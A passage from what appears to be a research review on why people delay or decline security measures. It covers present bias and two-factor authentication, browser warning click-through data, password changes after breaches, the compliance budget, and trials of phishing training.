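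Six of the 102 people in the banking group declined, compared with 31 of the 96 in the social media group. Zhan and colleagues count all 37 as cases of akrasia. But participants had said what they should do before they saw the scenario. A person can believe in extra login protection in general and reasonably think that a little-used social media account does not need it. In the auction of account logins, people also guarded their email far more closely than their other accounts.

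Logging in with a code took about the same effort in both scenarios, so the fivefold difference must come from how much people valued the protection. Present-biased people, like unbiased people, would respond to that value, because a large enough benefit can outweigh the effort even when discounted. The comparison is useful mainly as evidence against the idea that people refuse extra login protection whatever is at stake.

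Zhan and colleagues distinguish weakness of will from a mistaken weighing of costs and benefits. They describe a participant who thought more about the nuisance of waiting for a text message than about the added security. That person may have misjudged the trade-off, or may simply have disliked text messages, and in either case would not have acted against their own judgement. The survey did not separate such cases from weakness of will among the 37 people who refused.

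The drawbacks participants listed also fit present bias less well than they first appear to. Each participant had to name three, so the counts show which drawbacks came to mind, not how much they mattered.

| Drawback | Banking | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | 67 | 77 |
| Time | 73 | 55 |
| Needing a phone or other device | 65 | 51 |
| Doubts about its security | 17 | 17 |
| Codes that arrive late or fail | 14 | 13 |

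Nearly all of these drawbacks come after a person turns the protection on. Someone may lose their phone and be locked out years later, and entering a code takes a little effort at every login. In the simulated bank, two logins with 2FA already took longer than setting it up. Present bias gives extra weight only to the set-up and less weight to everything after it. It can explain why someone never gets round to enrolling, but not why the thought of typing codes for years puts them off.

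### Present bias among colleagues

Bad timing and present bias can also work together. In a 2026 theoretical model of employees, the burden of obeying a security rule varies randomly from day to day, and each person's delay raises the risk of a breach for everyone. Some employees are present-biased, and some of these know it. The model is not based on data, but a simplified example with invented numbers illustrates it.

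Suppose an update takes an employee 5 minutes on a quiet day and 15 on a busy one, and the two are equally likely. Each day of delay adds an expected loss worth 1 minute. An unbiased employee waits on busy days and updates on the first quiet one. Under this plan, the update time and delay losses from tomorrow onwards average 6 minutes in total, and waiting today adds 1. The resulting 7 minutes is less than the 15 the update takes on a busy day, but more than the 5 it takes on a quiet one.

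A present-biased employee who weights future minutes by 0.7 counts the 7 minutes as 4.9. That is less than the 5 minutes she would spend by acting now, so she waits even on a quiet day, expecting to act on the next one. When it comes, she makes the same calculation and waits again. If each day's delay takes 2 minutes instead of 1, she loses 9 minutes in total by waiting. She counts those as 6.3, so she acts on the first quiet day.

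The daily cost of delay depends partly on colleagues. Early on, when few people have installed the update, a breach is more likely and even biased employees may act. As more employees comply, one person's delay creates less risk, and the remaining biased employees have less reason to hurry. The model therefore predicts that compliance checks help most late in the process. It also predicts that people who know they procrastinate will act sooner than those who don't, because they know they can't rely on themselves to do it later.

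Late installation of an update by some employees at a real company would not be enough to confirm this, because they might be the busiest or might depend on a program that the update breaks. The employer would need to know whether those employees had quiet days when they could have installed it but didn't.

### Holding the cost constant

An experiment could separate bad timing from present bias by making every day equally convenient. Participants might sort pictures for fixed pay in ten identical sessions on consecutive days. At the start of each session, the screen would offer an unpaid protective step that takes ten minutes, so nobody could forget it. Until they completed it, participants would lose a fixed sum each day, worth two minutes of their time. The fixed deduction would also keep them from learning that nothing bad happens when they delay, which players in the update simulations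 did learn.

Because no later moment would be better, an unbiased person would complete the step on the first day, when it costs 10 minutes, rather than on the second, when it costs 12. As with the ten-minute update that saved 12, anyone who weights later costs by less than 0.83 would keep putting it off. Researchers could estimate the strength of the bias, not just detect it, by varying the daily deduction between participants.

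A second group would do the same work, except that some sessions, chosen at random, would have a tight deadline. If bad timing is the main cause of delay, this group would put the step off in deadline sessions and complete it in the next ordinary one, while the group with identical sessions would hardly delay at all. If present bias is the main cause, both groups would keep delaying, even in ordinary sessions.

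A third group would choose a day in advance. Half of them could change their minds on the day, and the computer would enforce the choice for the other half. People who picked the second day and then switched to the third would show the reversal that present bias predicts. Because the sessions would not change, a new deadline could not explain the switch. Researchers could also ask people beforehand whether they wanted the binding version. Unlike a varied schedule, expecting to procrastinate is a reason to want it.

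Records from ordinary life could provide a weaker version of this test if they included what users expected to do. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) reports that people using software to change their own habits made their settings easier over time but expected to make them stricter again soon. When people delay an update, a browser could ask when they plan to install it and log when they do. If users repeatedly missed their own dates, including on evenings when the computer was idle, a badly timed request would no longer be a good explanation for the delay.

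## What users do with real warnings, breaches and workplace rules

When Chrome or Firefox warns that a site may be dangerous, the user can turn back or click through to the page. This is a simpler decision than when to install an update, and Google and Mozilla already record it for users who agree to share usage data. These users have their own reasons for visiting the site, and the danger may be real.

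### How often people click through

Laboratory studies had suggested that most people ignore warnings. In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues asked 100 people to look up information online, and 55% to 100% of them clicked through a certificate warning, depending on the browser and the site. When another team repeated the study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had affected their behaviour, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

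In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings during ordinary browsing in the spring and early summer of 2013. The table shows how often people clicked through the warnings.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

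Users turned back at more than three-quarters of the malware and phishing warnings, so the belief that they always ignore warnings is wrong. They ignored Chrome's certificate warning at the highest rate, and it was also the warning Chrome showed most often.

These rates are shares of warnings rather than of people, which explains some of the gap between the browsers. Firefox stored a user's decision to accept a site's certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also gave users no way past the warnings for certain important sites, such as PayPal, so they never had the chance to turn back by choice. Akhawe and Felt estimate that blocking these sites could account for up to 15 of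 the 37 points in the gap.

The warning's design also mattered. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues report in *Improving SSL Warnings* that when Google briefly ran a version of Firefox's certificate warning in Chrome, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from about 30% to 44%.

Users seem to pay some attention to warnings. Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings about a certificate from an unknown issuer but only 57% of those about an expired one. In Firefox, a fifth of those who clicked through a certificate warning also unticked the option to remember their choice. But Chrome users made half of their decisions within 2.1 seconds, too little time to read much of the text.

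People also seem to weigh a warning against what they know of the site. Chrome users clicked through 11% to 25% of malware warnings, depending on the week. Akhawe and Felt suspect that the rate rose when a well-known site accidentally loaded an advertisement from a dangerous one, because visitors trusted the site more than the warning. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had not visited before, but reacted unpredictably when they knew the site.

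### When clicking through is a mistake

Google's list of malware and phishing sites is rarely wrong, so nearly everyone who clicks through a warning based on it reaches a dangerous page. Certificate warnings, as Herley argued, often result from a badly configured site rather than an attack. The browser usually cannot distinguish the two, and the usage records don't show which warnings were false alarms.

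Suppose that turning back from a warning takes a user two minutes of looking elsewhere, worth 60 cents at $18 an hour, and that an attack would cost $500. Turning back is then worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 830. The chance may well be lower than that for a certificate warning on a hobby site, but probably not for a malware warning. Without knowing the true rate of attacks, nobody can say how many of the 70% who clicked through in Chrome made a mistake.

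The pattern across warnings is consistent with users responding to the expected loss. Firefox users clicked through certificate warnings far more often than malware warnings, even though certificate warnings took three clicks to bypass and malware warnings took one. The effort of clicking therefore cannot explain the difference.

Technically skilled people did not always behave more safely. Linux users clicked through 18.2% of Firefox's malware warnings and 34.8% of its phishing warnings, compared with 7.1% and 8.9% for Windows users. Ignoring the malware warnings could be sensible, because little malicious software targets Linux. Linux gives no protection against a fake login page, though some users may have wanted to look at the page without typing anything into it.

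Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, just after a real warning, why they had responded as they did. Their reasons were many and varied with the situation. No single failure, such as no longer noticing familiar warnings, explained most of the decisions. People may misreport their reasons even a few seconds later, but their answers are better evidence of their beliefs than a count of clicks.

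### What a new design changed

Felt and colleagues tried to write a certificate warning that people would understand. They removed technical terms, shortened the text and gave examples of what an attacker might steal. In a survey, 49% of people who saw the new text correctly answered that a hacker might read their email, compared with 38% of those who saw the old text. The question had only two possible answers, so 49% is no better than guessing.

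They then showed the old and new warnings to randomly chosen users of test versions of Chrome in 2014. In the new design, a bright blue button led back to safety, and the link to the site appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced".

| Warning | Share of warnings heeded |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design, grey background | 58.3% |
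| New text, new design, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new design raised the share by 26 points, while the new wording made almost no difference. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone cannot explain the increase.

This agrees with the password experiments, where putting a warning on the button people were about to press worked best. In both cases the designers changed neither the risk nor the value of what the user wanted.

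A cost-benefit model does not easily explain so large an effect. The extra click takes perhaps two seconds, worth about one cent, and few users can have been so close to changing their minds that this would sway them. But the design also conveys information, since someone who cannot judge a certificate may reasonably take a prominent "Back to safety" button as advice from people who can. Others may not have noticed that they could go on.

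Some users who turned back may then have opened the site in another browser, and the records would still show them as heeding the warning. In Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019), 10% to 11.3% of users who saw a Chrome message said they would do this, compared with 4.7% to 8.5% for a redesigned Firefox message. If a tenth of Chrome's users did so, the 62% would fall to about 52%, still well above the old rate.

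Most users also see few warnings. Felt and colleagues found that most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that from October 2026 Chrome would also ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without an encrypted connection. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

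Chrome does not repeat the new warning for sites that the user visits regularly. Almuhimedi and colleagues' results suggest that people would often ignore it on those sites. Weinberger and Felt also argue, in *A Week to Remember*, that showing the same warning again to someone who thinks it is a false alarm makes the browser less trustworthy.

### Passwords after a breach

A browser warning gives users a choice, but after a company loses its customers' passwords, many of them never learn that they have a decision to make.

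*(How) Do People Change Their Passwords After a Breach?*, by Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, uses data from software that monitored the security behaviour of 249 people over almost two years. Sixty-three of them had accounts on at least one of nine sites, including Yahoo, that announced breaches in 2017 or 2018. Only 21 changed a password on a breached site afterwards, two within a month and eight within three months. Some of the later changes may have had nothing to do with the breach.

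Nine of the new passwords were stronger than the old ones, 11 were equally strong and one was weaker. The 21 people also had an average of 30 similar passwords on other sites, and changed about four of them in the following month. An attacker with the old password could therefore have tried it, or something close to it, on many of their other accounts.

Records of typed passwords are better evidence than survey answers, but they do not show whether the 63 people knew about the breaches. Many probably did not. In *Awareness, Intention, (In)Action*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues showed 413 people breaches that had exposed their data, and the participants had not known about 74% of those breaches. If people have never heard of a breach, their failure to act does not show how they weigh effort against risk.

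Zou, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, removed this problem by telling each of 1,386 Americans in 2022 about a real breach that had exposed a password linked to their email address. They recommended changing the password. Protection motivation theory holds that people protect themselves when they see a serious threat that could affect them and believe they can do something about it without too much trouble or expense.

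The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also read what criminals do with stolen passwords, a third also read instructions for changing the password and a note that it takes only a few minutes, and the fourth saw both additions. Two weeks later, 1,175 participants reported what they had done.

| Message | Intended to change the password | Reported changing it |
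|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 58.2% | 22.7% |
| With the threat | 67.3% | 28.0% |
| With instructions | 62.9% | 27.3% |
| With both | 62.3% | 31.1% |

Compared with the bare recommendation, the threat raised intentions, and the threat and instructions together raised reported changes (p = 0.02 for each). These results only weakly support Zou and colleagues' conclusion that people usually need both the threat and the instructions to act. Tests across all four groups found no significant difference in intentions or actions, and the three longer messages did not differ significantly from one another. The combined message did three points better than the threat alone, with a margin of error of about seven. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the threat alone also increased reported changes.

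The instructions were meant to make changing the password seem easier and less burdensome, but they did neither. In the online wallpaper shop, by contrast, a message listing protective steps had improved every behaviour the researchers measured. Zou and colleagues suggest that simulated sites lack the obstacles people meet on real ones. In their study, 86 participants found that their account no longer existed or that they could not get into it, sometimes because the reset email never arrived.

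Overall, 63% of people intended to change the password and 27% said they had, a gap much larger than the effect of any message. Those who changed it did so after a day and a half on average, so people tended to do it almost at once or not at all within the two weeks. Some may have forgotten or procrastinated, while others may have said yes out of politeness without caring much.

Even the 27% may be too high. The researchers offered a dollar for a screenshot of the confirmation email, and only 77 of the 319 people who said they had changed their password sent one. Most of the others could not find the email or preferred not to share it, so a missing screenshot does not mean someone lied. In the monitoring study, only two of 63 people had changed a breached password within a month. Being told about the breach and expecting a follow-up survey probably explain much of the difference between the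 studies, and overstated answers may explain some of it.

### Reasons for leaving a password alone

Most of the accounts in Zou and colleagues' study mattered little to their owners. Among people who knew they had an account, 87% logged in once a year or less, and about three-quarters of participants called theirs unimportant. Across both surveys, the most common reasons people gave for not changing the password were that they no longer used the account (471 mentions), had no account on the site as far as they knew (321) and had nothing sensitive stored there (166). In another 120 mentions, people said they had done something else instead, such as changing other passwords.

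These are good reasons if the stolen password opens only the unused account. At $18 an hour, five minutes spent changing it would cost $1.50 and protect nothing of value. If the same password also opens the user's email, a 1% chance of losing $500 makes the change worth $5. Among people with an account, 12% knew they had used the password elsewhere and 44% were unsure whether they had.

People who knew they had reused the password had about three times the odds of intending to change it as those who had not, but they were no more likely to report changing it. These users had the most to lose, so this looks like a failure to act on a sound judgement. But some may have changed the password on their important accounts and left it on the breached site, which would protect them just as well.

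Users were also less likely to change their password after an older breach, with the odds falling by about 11% for each year that had passed. Some people take a few years without harm as a sign that none will come, much as players in the simulated update games learned to wait. Zou and colleagues argue that the risk does not fall over time, but a user who has seen no harm in five years has at least some reason to think that nobody is using the password.

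Mayer and colleagues went back to their participants after about six months, and 108 took part. Participants had been "very likely" to change the breached password in 71 of 122 cases, and reported doing so in 42 cases overall. For turning on 2FA, the figures were 46 and 18 out of 147. The researchers also counted the reasons people gave for not acting on a list of steps that ranged from new passwords to legal action:

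| Reason | Share of 314 answers |
|---|---|
| Not concerned | 25% |
| The step was unnecessary | 16% |
| No account, as far as they knew | 10% |
| Forgot | 9% |
| Inconvenient | 8% |
| Nothing they did would help | 8% |

Inconvenience was a much less common reason for inaction than lack of concern. Many unconcerned participants thought criminals would not target them, often because they had little money or had stored nothing important on the site. Home users had given Wash similar explanations. Some obstacles were mistaken beliefs. One participant thought they could not afford a breach notification service, although most are free.

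Mayer and colleagues argue that inaction after a breach can be justified. They cite a study by Breen and others, which found that none of six kinds of cybercrime affected more than 3.5% of Americans a year. They add that consumers cannot respond to every breach because they have a limited "compliance budget", a concept from research on employees.

### The compliance budget

Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham proposed the compliance budget in 2008 to explain why employees break security rules. They argued that employees have a limited tolerance for extra effort that benefits the organisation. Each security task uses up some of that tolerance, and once it runs out, employees look for ways around the rules.

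Suppose an employee will accept 20 minutes of security work a week (the figures here are invented). Login codes take ten minutes and locking documents away takes five. A new rule about encrypting attachments adds another ten, for a total of 25. She then drops a task, perhaps locking documents away, because nobody checks it. The new rule could leave the company less safe overall, even if it would be worth ten minutes on its own.

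Employees who limit the effort they spend on security rules are not necessarily biased. Each extra minute is harder to spare as a deadline gets closer, and the employee makes the effort while the employer bears most of the loss from a breach. Refusing to comply can therefore be the employee's best choice even when it is bad for the company.

In interviews, 17 employees of two large companies explained why they did or did not follow security rules. Their decisions depended on the costs and benefits they expected for themselves and for the organisation. Interviews like these can show that people think about effort, but not whether there is a fixed limit to the effort they will make, or where that limit lies.

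Later research supports the view that effort discourages compliance. Mayer and colleagues cite a study by Crossler and others in which time and inconvenience strongly discouraged employees from fully following rules about using their own devices for work. In another, by Jenkins and others, high effort weakened the link between employees' intention to follow security policy and whether they did so. Neither finding shows that people have a compliance budget, because a person who judged each rule separately would also avoid the ones that took more effort. To test for a budget, researchers would have to add work under one rule and see whether compliance with an unrelated rule fell.

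Employees who break a security rule may still try to protect information. In 2014, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse drew on 118 interviews at a large multinational company to describe "shadow security", in which staff who thought they could not follow the official rules and still do their work devised their own protections. Counting only broken rules would make these staff look careless, just as counting unchanged passwords misses people who deleted their accounts instead.

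### Phishing training

Many organisations spend employees' time on phishing exercises. The employer sends a fake phishing email, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page of training. Large randomised trials have found that these exercises achieve little.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month trial in which more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation received ten simulated phishing emails. Trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained employees, or about one fewer failure for every 59 emails. Recently completing the annual security course made no significant difference.

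Rozema and Davis reported a similar result the same year from 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Training had no significant effect on how often people clicked on phishing emails or reported them. How hard the email was to spot mattered more. People clicked on 7% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones. In the healthcare trial, the share who clicked ranged from about 2% to 31%, depending on the email.

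These results seem to contradict the Dutch ministry's experiment, where trained employees were less likely to give away their passwords, but the two studies measured different outcomes. The healthcare trial counted clicks on a link, and someone can click out of curiosity and then notice that the login page is fake. The ministry also tested one round of information and experience, whereas the healthcare staff went through months of exercises as part of normal work.

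Clicking on a phishing email is weak evidence about how people weigh risks against effort, because an employee who mistakes a fake notice about holiday rules for a real one does not know there is a risk to weigh. The training page is more relevant, because it interrupts people who know what it is for and can close it. In the healthcare trial, three-quarters of users spent a minute or less on the page, and about a third closed it immediately.

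Employees who closed the training page may have given too much weight to immediate costs, but a good judge of the training would also have closed it. For some kinds of material, employees who completed more sessions were more likely to fail later tests. Employees who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to fail, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with. Most of those who closed the page probably lost very little, though they couldn't have known that at the time.
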